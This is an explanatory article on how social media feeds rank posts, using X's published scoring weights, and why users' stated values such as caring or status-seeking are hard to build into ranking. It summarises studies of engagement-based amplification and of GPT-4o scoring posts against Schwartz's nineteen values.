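# Turning users' stated values into feed ranking

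## How a feed is ranked and why a stated value has no place in the formula

A social media feed is a list of posts that software picks and orders for each user every time they open the app. This software is a type of recommender system, a group that also includes software for choosing songs, films, news stories and things to buy. Twitter began by showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Large platforms today mostly sort posts by a score based chiefly on engagement, meaning recorded likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent.

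Users can also say what they want, for example by asking for "more caring, less status-seeking". This is a stated preference. Platforms that infer what users want from clicks and viewing time rely on revealed preferences, which often differ from stated ones. The request also roughly expresses two value priorities, one for caring and one for status. A value priority is how much a person wants one value to count against others in what they see. Engineers have no obvious place to put these priorities because the usual scoring formula has no term for caring or status.

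*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the research agenda for this problem. Its twenty-one authors came from universities, from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, and from civil-society groups. They define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a phrase from value-sensitive design. They compiled a list of values that matter for recommenders, put it to about 40 people from member organisations of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and described how a company turns a value into a measurement and the measurement into a product change. Their open problems include better measures of values, controls that people want to use, and feedback other than behaviour. Much of the later research on value-based ranking addresses one of these problems.

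### From millions of posts to one list

Stray and colleagues give a simplified outline of the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking gives each of these a score. Re-ranking compares the posts with one another and reorders them so that no single subject or source fills the screen.

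X (formerly Twitter) offers the best public view of these stages in a working product because it publishes the code of its "For You" feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that X added its production weights on 13 August 2026. Updates have followed.

When a user opens the feed, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. A machine-learning model called Phoenix searches the rest of the network for posts that fit the user's past reactions. Together these posts form the inventory, the set available for ranking at that moment. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, gives the inventory's size as a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts containing words the user has muted.

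Phoenix then uses the user's history of reactions to estimate how likely they are to like, reply to, repost or report each candidate post, among other actions. The description that X (2026) published with its May release lists fifteen such actions. By August, JOPR counted about sixty predicted quantities, some of them continuous, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at a post. Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates.

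### The weighted sum

A separate step turns all these predictions into one number. For a post *p* and a user *u*, the formula is

$$\text{score}(p,u) = \sum_{r} w_r \times P(r \mid p,u)$$

where *r* runs over the possible reactions, *P* is the predicted probability that this user reacts to this post in that way, and *w* is the weight, a number for how much the reaction counts. Reactions that signal displeasure carry negative weights.

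The newest weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code. In a release after 24 November 2026, a like has a weight of 0.708, sending the post by direct message 5, copying its link 20, and pressing "not interested" −55.72. The following example uses an invented viewer, two invented posts and made-up probabilities. In post A, an acquaintance announces a promotion with a photograph of the new corner office. In post B, another acquaintance is drawing up a rota to cook for a neighbour who has just come home from hospital. The sum below leaves out all other reactions.

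| Reaction | Weight | Probability, A | Contribution, A | Probability, B | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.040 | 0.0283 | 0.100 | 0.0708 |
| Send by message | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.004 | 0.0200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.0800 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.001 | −0.0557 | 0.001 | −0.0557 |
| Score | | | 0.1026 | | 0.0551 |

The promotion (post A) ranks first even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like the cooking rota, because she is slightly more likely to pass the promotion on to somebody. The order is also fragile. If the predicted chance of "not interested" for the promotion rose from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, its score would drop to 0.0469 and the rota would rank first.

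Each weight in X's formula multiplies the probability that this viewer will react to the post in a particular way. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a modest weight would make its effect negligible. A weight therefore reflects both how much the platform wants a reaction and how often that reaction occurs. X added a comment to the code to explain this because many readers of the August release had divided the weight of a report, −234, by that of a like, then 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. When a user says that caring matters a great deal, even a very clear statement is not enough to set a weight, because it doesn't include how often any reaction occurs.

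X adjusts the summed scores before settling the order. It scales down repeated posts by the same author. In the August code, the top one keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and none keeps less than 25%. If two other posts by the newly promoted acquaintance already stood higher in the list, post A's score would fall from 0.1026 to 0.0449, and it would rank below the rota. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. A last pass over roughly the top 150 posts accepts somewhat lower scores for more variety. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, because visibility checks after ranking will remove a few.

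The weights soon change. Twitter's 2023 code made a reply worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary from CSMaP, a New York University research centre. In August 2026 a reply was worth 5. The form of the calculation has changed much less, and X is not the only platform to use it. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score as a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

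### Why "more caring" matches no term

Suppose the viewer in the example tells the platform that she wants more caring posts, like the cooking rota, and fewer status-seeking ones. Every weight in the sum applies to something a person does with a post, such as liking it, sharing it or muting its author. Caring is a quality of what the post expresses, so no setting of the existing weights isolates it. For example, a higher weight on replies would promote quarrels as well as requests for help.

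The ranking reflects her wishes only to the extent that her reactions follow them. If she reacts warmly to caring posts, their predicted probabilities will rise. But if she lingers over the corner office out of envy, that also counts in the post's favour, because X gives every predicted second of viewing a small positive weight (0.004 in August). The ranking model learns relevance from sequences of engagement, which don't include a written statement that she values caring. X's code does take in some explicit wishes, such as muted words, blocked accounts and followed topics, but these specify words, people and subjects rather than values.

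A ranking formula can include terms that do not come from ordinary behaviour, and platforms have added some. Stray and colleagues describe systems at Facebook and YouTube that survey a small share of users about posts or videos. A model can then predict how everyone else would have answered, and the score can include that prediction. X labels posts that fish for replies and says that predicted replies to them do not count towards their rank, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was active. A working feed on Bluesky, a smaller network where outsiders can run their own ranking, goes further. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes this feed, which has more than 60,000 daily users and scores each post for engagement and for how constructive it is, weighting the two equally unless the user changes the setting. But the feed's designers chose constructiveness and built a scorer for it, and there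 is no ready-made scorer for a user who asks for caring, tradition or independence of mind.

A feature whose name sounds like a value can also be a measure of behaviour. Mick lists a penalty named "negativity" among the features that X has built but left switched off. It would cut a post's score by 70% if the post came from an account the user does not follow and either its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes or its links drew an unusually high number of clicks. The rule does not use the content of the post, so it could penalise a widely shared appeal for a missing child as easily as an insult.

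Leaving values out of the formula doesn't make it neutral either. Bernstein and colleagues argue that feeds already embed values, mainly personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation, because engagement signals record how an individual responds to a post. If so, a viewer who asks for caring is asking to change a balance of values that somebody has already chosen, if only by default. The argument seems right about which values feeds favor, but inferring values from a set of weights takes more interpretation than the word "embed" suggests, because people copy links for all sorts of reasons.

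### Values, topics, moods and tastes

Recommenders are good at topics, and a designer in a hurry may treat "caring" as one more. Four invented posts show why this fails.

The post "Final score 2–1, and the keeper is out for six weeks with his knee" has a topic, football, that a classifier can recognise. "This puppy fell asleep in his dinner bowl" also has a topic, but people who want more posts like it usually want the mood. A fourteen-part deadpan thread on the history of the zip fastener appeals to a taste, since some readers love the form and tone whatever the subject, and others scroll past. "Mrs Okafor is home from hospital and can't stand for long. I'm doing Monday and Tuesday, who can cook on Thursday?" expresses a value, because the writer treats another person's welfare as worth trouble.

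The same value can appear under any topic, and posts on one topic can serve different values. In Stray and colleagues' football example, a post that organises a party to watch the match may serve connection, while a post with scores and injuries serves knowledge. A topic filter would promote or demote both. Mood is also a poor guide to values. A post about a death in the family is sad, but it may be what a person who values caring wants to see, and a system that translated "more caring" into "more cheerful" would hide it. Taste is closest to what engagement already captures, since a reader who enjoys deadpan threads tends to read them to the end.

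Values also apply more widely than the other three. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sees values as standards that hold across situations, whether a person is among friends, colleagues or strangers, whereas norms and attitudes tend to belong to a particular context. Values also trade off against one another, while a liking for puppies need not compete with a liking for football. A request for more caring therefore affects the whole feed, including posts on subjects the user never thought to mention.

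The request could still mean posts that express caring, as the rota does, or posts that give the reader an occasion to care, as when somebody mentions a bereavement without emotion and asks for nothing. Stray and colleagues say that to support empathy, a system would need to find posts of the second kind, among others. They consider it an unsolved problem to predict how a particular user will relate to an item, as opposed to analysing the item alone.

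### Four translations

To follow a user's stated values, a ranking system has to turn the user's words into priorities, score posts against those values, order the posts by score, and keep the feed consistent with the values over time.

Turning words into priorities is hard because ordinary requests indicate a direction but not an amount. "More caring" might mean a few extra posts or a feed full of them, for tonight or permanently. Stray and colleagues find the same vagueness in a simple control like "show less about football", which may or may not cover an athlete's political protest and doesn't specify how large a change to expect. Elicitation, which means any procedure that gets people to state their priorities, can remove some of the doubt, but it takes effort. Wording affects the answers, and respondents tend towards answers that others would approve of. Most controls also never attract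 more than a few percent of users.

A ranking formula can use a value only when each post has a value score, a number for how strongly the post expresses that value. Researchers call producing this score operationalising the value. This is difficult even for a well-studied concept like hate speech, whose definition is still disputed. Bernstein and colleagues warn that a score never fully matches the value it stands for, and that optimisation can exploit the difference. For example, if a score for caring responds to warm phrasing, the feed will promote warmly phrased posts, even those that don't express caring.

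Even with these scores, the system still needs a rule for ordering the posts. Suppose the cooking rota scores 0.9 and the promotion 0 on a scale of caring from 0 to 1, and the system adds that score to the sum with its own weight. The rota moves ahead of the promotion only if the weight is above about 0.053, and a weight of 5 would outweigh every like and share in the example. The viewer's sentence doesn't determine which weight to use. The choice is harder with several values, because a single post can express one that she wants and one that she doesn't, as when a fundraiser boasts about the total. Some wishes also concern the list as a whole. Diversity of viewpoint, for example, is a property of a set of posts, so a model that scores each post alone cannot measure it.

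Keeping a feed faithful to a user's stated values over time depends on parts of the pipeline that users don't directly control. Re-ranking can only reorder the posts that candidate generation delivers. X uses past reactions to search outside followed accounts, so a person whose history is full of posts about corner offices may have few about cooking rotas to promote. The ranking weights also change. "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72, while a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A weight for caring fixed in August would have lost almost 30% of its value relative to a like by the end of November, even if the user's request had not changed. Stray and colleagues report that product teams often protect an improvement from later changes by setting numeric guardrails, which limit how far any change may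 lower the relevant measure. The teams also keep surveying people, because a measure drifts away from the idea behind it and people change their minds about what is important to them.

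## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what users value

A platform could avoid most of this work by inferring users' values from their behaviour instead of asking about them. Behavioural data is plentiful, takes no effort from users and covers tastes that nobody would think to mention in a questionnaire. But the inference assumes that people choose what they want. If a viewer lingers over a post about an acquaintance's new corner office, the platform would conclude that she wants to see more posts like it, even if she doesn't.

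### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled mathematically what happens when behaviour does not reveal what users value. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. The platform in the model wants only to make its users better off, so any problems come from how it interprets behaviour, not from selling advertising.

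Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how such visits turn out.

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self benefits from the posts, by an average of *v* each. After each post its interest continues with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1−*q*) posts on average. Then it has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as posts hook the impulsive self. Each post does so with probability *p*, which the paper calls moreishness, and this phase lasts *p*/(1−*p*) posts on average. Throughout, each post costs the user *W*, the benefit she could have had from doing something else. The expected length of a visit,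 *T*, and its expected net benefit, *S*, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so the reflective self stays interested for ten posts. The platform then picks increasingly moreish posts and changes nothing else.

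| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed (*T*) | Net benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would run to 19 posts and leave the user 4 worse off, so she stops opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". A platform that tracks only the length of visits would seem to be doing well until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest at exactly the point where the benefit has fallen to zero.

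Now suppose the platform had instead found content with no moreishness that holds the reflective self's interest for 14 posts. The visit would again last 14 posts, but the net benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell from the length of the visit which of these two changes it has made. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed based on the user's activity would have the same difficulty, even though its maker had no interest in capturing her attention.

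Moreish posts can also be good ones. If *v* rose with moreishness, say as 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit would climb from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and then decline, while visits kept getting longer. Engagement would then be a sound guide only up to the peak, and the platform cannot see where the peak is. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often real feeds are past the peak. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice rather than a finding.

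### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid the page. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the emotions its author expressed, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated partisanship, hostility towards the other political side, and how the tweet made them feel about each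 side.

The newest-first list is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people chose to follow. The table shows the difference the engagement ranking made, in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings of the newest-first tweets typically spread.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
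| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If people's reactions revealed what they want, the engagement ranking should score much better in the last two rows. It scores only slightly better in the first of them and worse in the second. Yet people do use engagement-ranked feeds more. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. In the Twitter audit, the engagement ranking clearly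 conflicted with readers' stated preferences only over politics, and readers felt slightly happier with its tweets (+0.12).

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement feed.

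The feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It became less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility removed much more of it without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

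There were only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit is therefore good evidence that stated and revealed preferences differ, but weaker evidence about what a full feed ranked by stated preference would look like.

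### Which values an engagement feed contains

Anger and partisanship are not values in Schwartz's sense. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, as part of their work on whether people can recognise value-ranked feeds, measured how strongly X's "For You" feed expressed each of his 19 values. A language model gave every post a value score from 0, for absent or contradicted, to 6, for strongly expressed. The researchers added up the scores for each value and discounted them by position, because readers notice the top of a feed most:

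$$\text{value strength} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{s_i}{\log_2(i+2)}$$

Here *s* is a post's value score and *i* is its position, starting from 0. The first post counts in full, the second at 63%, the third at 50% and the twentieth at 23%. A post about a cooking rota with a caring score of 5 would add 5 to the strength of caring in first place and about 1.4 in tenth. Twenty posts that all expressed a value as strongly as possible would give that value a total strength of about 42.

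Hedonism (pleasure) scored highest at 8.86, followed by stimulation (novelty and excitement) at 7.13. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14 and values with a social focus 1.55. The differences are large, but all the scores are low. Dividing these scores by the sum of the discounts, about 7 for twenty posts, gives hedonism an average of roughly 1.3 out of 6, where 1 means that a post reflects the value slightly. The social values average about 0.2.

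These figures come from 47 people's feeds. Hedonism and stimulation are also two of the three values on which the language model did worse than individual human annotators, though only slightly. A bigger difficulty is that value strength describes what a feed contains, whatever the cause. If people mostly post about pleasure and novelty, a feed in any order will be full of both. Finding out what the ranking contributes requires comparing the feed with the inventory of posts it came from.

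### When the ranking runs against its users

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. The researchers then estimated how much expressing a value raised a post's chance of moving from those available posts into the ranked feed. They call this effect amplification.

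The ranking most amplified the values Schwartz calls conservation, which are tradition, security and conformity (a coefficient of 0.133). It slightly amplified openness to change (0.034), which includes stimulation. It demoted self-enhancement, which covers achievement, power, wealth and reputation (−0.036), and self-transcendence, which includes caring and tolerance (−0.054). A user who wanted "more caring, less status-seeking" would therefore have got less of both. The result also complicates the idea that engagement ranking simply favours the individual over the group. Pleasure and novelty may dominate the feed largely because people post so much about them.

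Participants had also reported their own values. Epstein and colleagues compared each person's order of the 19 values with the order in posts from accounts they followed and the order in which the feed ranking amplified them. They used a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. People's own values matched those in posts from followed accounts fairly well (0.302) but did not match those the feed ranking amplified (−0.150), and this mismatch was worse for Democrats. The researchers then looked at which values people reacted to.

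| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends her values, the ranking learns that she replies to such posts, and she sees more of them. This loop could also weaken the effect of an explicit request to see fewer such posts, since her replies would keep training the ranking to show her more.

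The mismatch seems well supported, and the replication largely reproduced it, but the explanation is less certain. The data cover 961 personal reactions by 149 people, including about 65 replies, and the researchers say the causal claim still needs a test. The calculation also seems to compare everyone's values with a single set of amplification figures for the whole sample. If so, it shows that X's amplification generally conflicted with what most participants valued, but it is weaker evidence that X had learned each person's particular dislikes.

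Press accounts went further. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens by claiming that the algorithm learns what users hate and shows them more of it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this. The best support for the loop comes from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, whose response 404 Media added to its story. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait. The month before, X had changed it so that a predicted reply to a friend's post counted fifteen times as much, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

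### The case for behaviour

X's repair interpreted behaviour more carefully, without using stated preferences, on the theory that a reply to a friend means something different from a reply to a stranger. Similarly, the table above shows that reposts track people's values better than likes do, and likes better than replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar view from a day-long workshop of 18 experts, with seven large platforms represented. Participants said that the reactions most useful for keeping users in the long run tend to take effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment.

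Stated preferences also have defects. People may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer they think the researcher wants, and economists have often trusted choices over statements for such reasons. Reading time can also reveal a taste that the reader has never put into words, such as one for deadpan threads. Reflective wishes are not always better guides to enjoyment, either. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations for what people actually want with recommendations for what they ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations for what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. With the ideal recommendations, they felt that their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The title describes these users as better off, but someone who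 wants to look at puppies for an hour after work could reasonably disagree.

Asking people what they want also doesn't reliably produce the feed that critics of engagement hope for. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms have often been disappointed when they tried this, because users express fairly positive attitudes towards nudity, bad language and partisan speech. Similarly, people in the Twitter audit were content to keep attacks on their opponents.

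The strongest behavioural evidence that a feed benefits people is that they come back. Cunningham and colleagues collected tests in which platforms gave some users a roughly chronological feed. In 2020, this change reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a similar long-term test saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so retention, meaning continued use of the platform, is much better evidence of benefit than scrolling. But retention is a coarse measure. The user in the worked example returns whether each visit brings her 5 or 1, and we can't tell from her return which values she wants more of. These tests also compared chronological feeds with the platforms' full rankings, which use more than engagement predictions.

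Defaults can affect what people do as much as preferences can. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure alone shows how many people prefer hidden like counts.

### Asking about single posts

Platforms have learned the limits of engagement as a measure of what users value largely by tracking retention. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. When YouTube later demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random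 group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. One would expect this pattern if the quality terms had been holding back posts that tempt people to keep scrolling, though it doesn't prove that they were.

The signals in these cases still came from behaviour or from the platform's idea of quality. Item-level surveys are a more direct source. They ask a user about one post, for example whether it was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The platforms show the question to a small random sample of users, so the answers don't over-represent the minority who click on everything or who like adjusting settings. The ranking formula then uses predicted answers, as in the Facebook and YouTube systems described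 earlier.

There is some evidence that using explicit feedback in ranking changes feeds. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In other Facebook work, a model trained on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues endorse wider use of such surveys but know of no clear public evidence for the link to retention.

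Models predict users' survey answers poorly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains roughly 4% of the variation. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Most posts qualify as "worth your time", and YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to get more varied answers. Asking about the whole experience doesn't solve the problem either, because even large ranking changes typically move general well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

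Like behaviour, a survey answer about a single post leaves the viewer's reason open. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress, and they recommend using surveys to ask which. But a plain "yes, worth my time" is hardly more informative than the like. A viewer who gives that answer about the cooking rota may value caring, live next door to Mrs Okafor, or be collecting ideas for cheap dinners. A ranking that predicted her answers perfectly would show her more posts she approves of, but those answers wouldn't reveal how much she wants caring to count against achievement when one post offers both.

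## Choosing a list of values and scoring posts against it

A feed can weigh caring against achievement only if every post has a score for both. This requires a value list, the fixed set of values that the system can recognise, and a classifier, a program that scores each post for those values. Both limit what a user can ask for, because a value missing from the list has no effect on the feed, and the classifier's scores determine what each listed value means in practice.

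No list can include every value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that one earlier project catalogued more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They preferred a short list of broad values, because most narrower values are special cases of broad ones. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a library of 78 values, so that users can pick one close to what they mean.

### Nineteen values in a circle

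The short list comes from Schwartz. His original 1992 theory had ten values and drew on questionnaire answers from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version has 19 values and draws on answers from 6,059 people in ten countries.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring (devotion to people one is close to), dependability, universal concern (equality and justice for everyone), preservation of nature, tolerance |
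| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), dominance (power over people), resources (wealth), face (reputation) |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others), humility |

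Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, have similar motives. Values on opposite sides are in tension. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. The circle is continuous, and some values sit on a border, as humility does between conservation and self-transcendence.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose this theory largely for its circle, because a ranking has to promote some values at the expense of others. A designer can use the circle to predict which requests will conflict. "More caring, less status-seeking" is consistent because the two values sit on opposite sides of the circle. "More tradition and more independent thinking" asks for two values that tend to conflict. But the theory describes people's motives, and a single post can still express opposite values, as the fundraiser's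 post boasting about the total does.

Users also have to be more exact when choosing from the list than they are in ordinary speech. Schwartz's caring covers family, friends and others close to a person, while concern for strangers belongs to universal concern. A viewer who wants to see both the cooking rota and an appeal for earthquake victims has to choose both values. "Status-seeking" could mean achievement, dominance, resources, face or all four. Some of Schwartz's terms are obscure, so the researchers renamed several for their users with advice from a cultural psychologist. "Face" became "reputation" and "universal concern" became "equality".

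### From a definition to a number

The classifier is GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, with written instructions. It receives the text of a post, any images, and the title and description of any link. It also receives the definitions of all 19 values and two posts that the researchers scored by hand. It returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each value. The figures for value strength in X's feed are based on these scores.

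Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask for all 19 scores at once because the values are related. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) provides some support for this approach. It describes MoVa, a benchmark with 16 labelled datasets and four value frameworks, on which carefully designed prompts for several values at once still worked when applied to other subject areas and value lists.

One post in the study is about how a series of managers fought to make its writer a vice-president at Amazon. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement, 5 for self-directed actions, 4 for self-directed thoughts, 3 for dominance and 0 for caring. These scores look sensible, but the post also got 2 for humility, which is harder to explain.

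The hand-scored examples affect the meaning of a value as much as its definition does. One example is a post reporting that somebody shot people carrying white flags, including a child. The researchers gave it 6 for caring and 5 for equality. Nothing in the post suggests that the writer knew the victims, so by Schwartz's definition it should score high on universal concern and lower on caring. The example teaches the model a broader sense of caring, which may be closer to what most users mean by the word.

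When the researchers scored 212,663 posts from X this way, 94.4% had a score above 0 for at least one value, but each individual value was absent from most posts.

### Checking the scores against human readers

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the classifier against human ratings of the same posts, taken from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Epstein's team collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X and recruited 1,079 other Americans to rate 30 posts each. The raters first completed a short training and passed a test on what the values mean. A typical post had six raters.

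The test compares the model's score for a post with the average human rating. Suppose four people rate the cooking rota for caring and give it 6, 5, 4 and 1, an average of 4. If the model gives it 5, its error is 1. The researchers then compare each person's rating with the average of the other three. These errors are 2.67, 1.33, 0 and 4, an average of 2.

On 4,562 posts, the model had a mean error of 0.95, compared with 1.07 for an individual person. The model also did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. Errors were larger for both on caring, at 1.31 for the model and 1.62 for a person.

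Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that the model did worse than people on stimulation, achievement and hedonism. The detailed figures confirm this for stimulation (1.05 against 0.93) and achievement (0.98 against 0.93), but on hedonism the model did better than people (1.02 against 1.23). The third value on which it did worse is personal security (0.63 against 0.46). If the detailed figures are right, there is less reason to doubt that hedonism ranks first in X's feed.

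A low mean error is weaker evidence than it seems, because most posts express most values faintly or not at all. A program that gave every post 0 for every value would have a mean error of about 0.8, by a rough calculation from the average ratings that Epstein and colleagues report. That is lower than GPT-4o's error, but the program would be useless for ranking because every post would get the same scores.

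Ranking depends more on whether people see a value in the posts that the model selects for it. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o with similar instructions to find posts for each value before anyone rated them. The table shows the average human rating, from 0 to 6, for posts that the model scored 4 or more on a value and for the other posts.

| Value | Posts the model scored 4 or more | Other posts |
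|---|---|---|
| Preservation of nature | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Universal concern | 2.45 | 0.85 |
| Achievement | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 |

The model's selections scored significantly higher on every value except humility. Its scores are informative for nature and caring but barely informative for dominance and humility. Most readers see only a little achievement in the posts that the model scores highly for it. If a feed demotes those posts for a user who wants less status-seeking, it will also demote some that the user would not have objected to.

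### When readers see different values

People also disagree with one another. Epstein and colleagues compared the 19 scores that each of two people gave the same post, and the rank correlation between the two sets averaged only 0.201.

This measure can be low even when readers mostly agree. If two readers each see one value faintly in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is about −0.05. The rating procedure may also have magnified small differences, because raters first decided whether a post emphasised outcomes for oneself or for others, and then considered only the values on the branches they had chosen. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare methods and advise against reading them as absolute measures of quality.

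Some disagreements between raters are easy to understand. In one post, an American football player who has just turned professional thanks his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in it, reasoning that people should thank those who inspire them. Another saw a story about the player's success. For a viewer who wants more caring and less status-seeking, the post should move up the feed on the first reading and down on the second. Raters also split over a post about a magnetic storm. One thought the writer was kindly keeping others informed, while another focused on the beauty of the northern lights.

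Readers' own values seem to influence which values they see in a post. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, dominance and resources, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it. Caring was not among the eight, although it was one of the values on which raters differed most.

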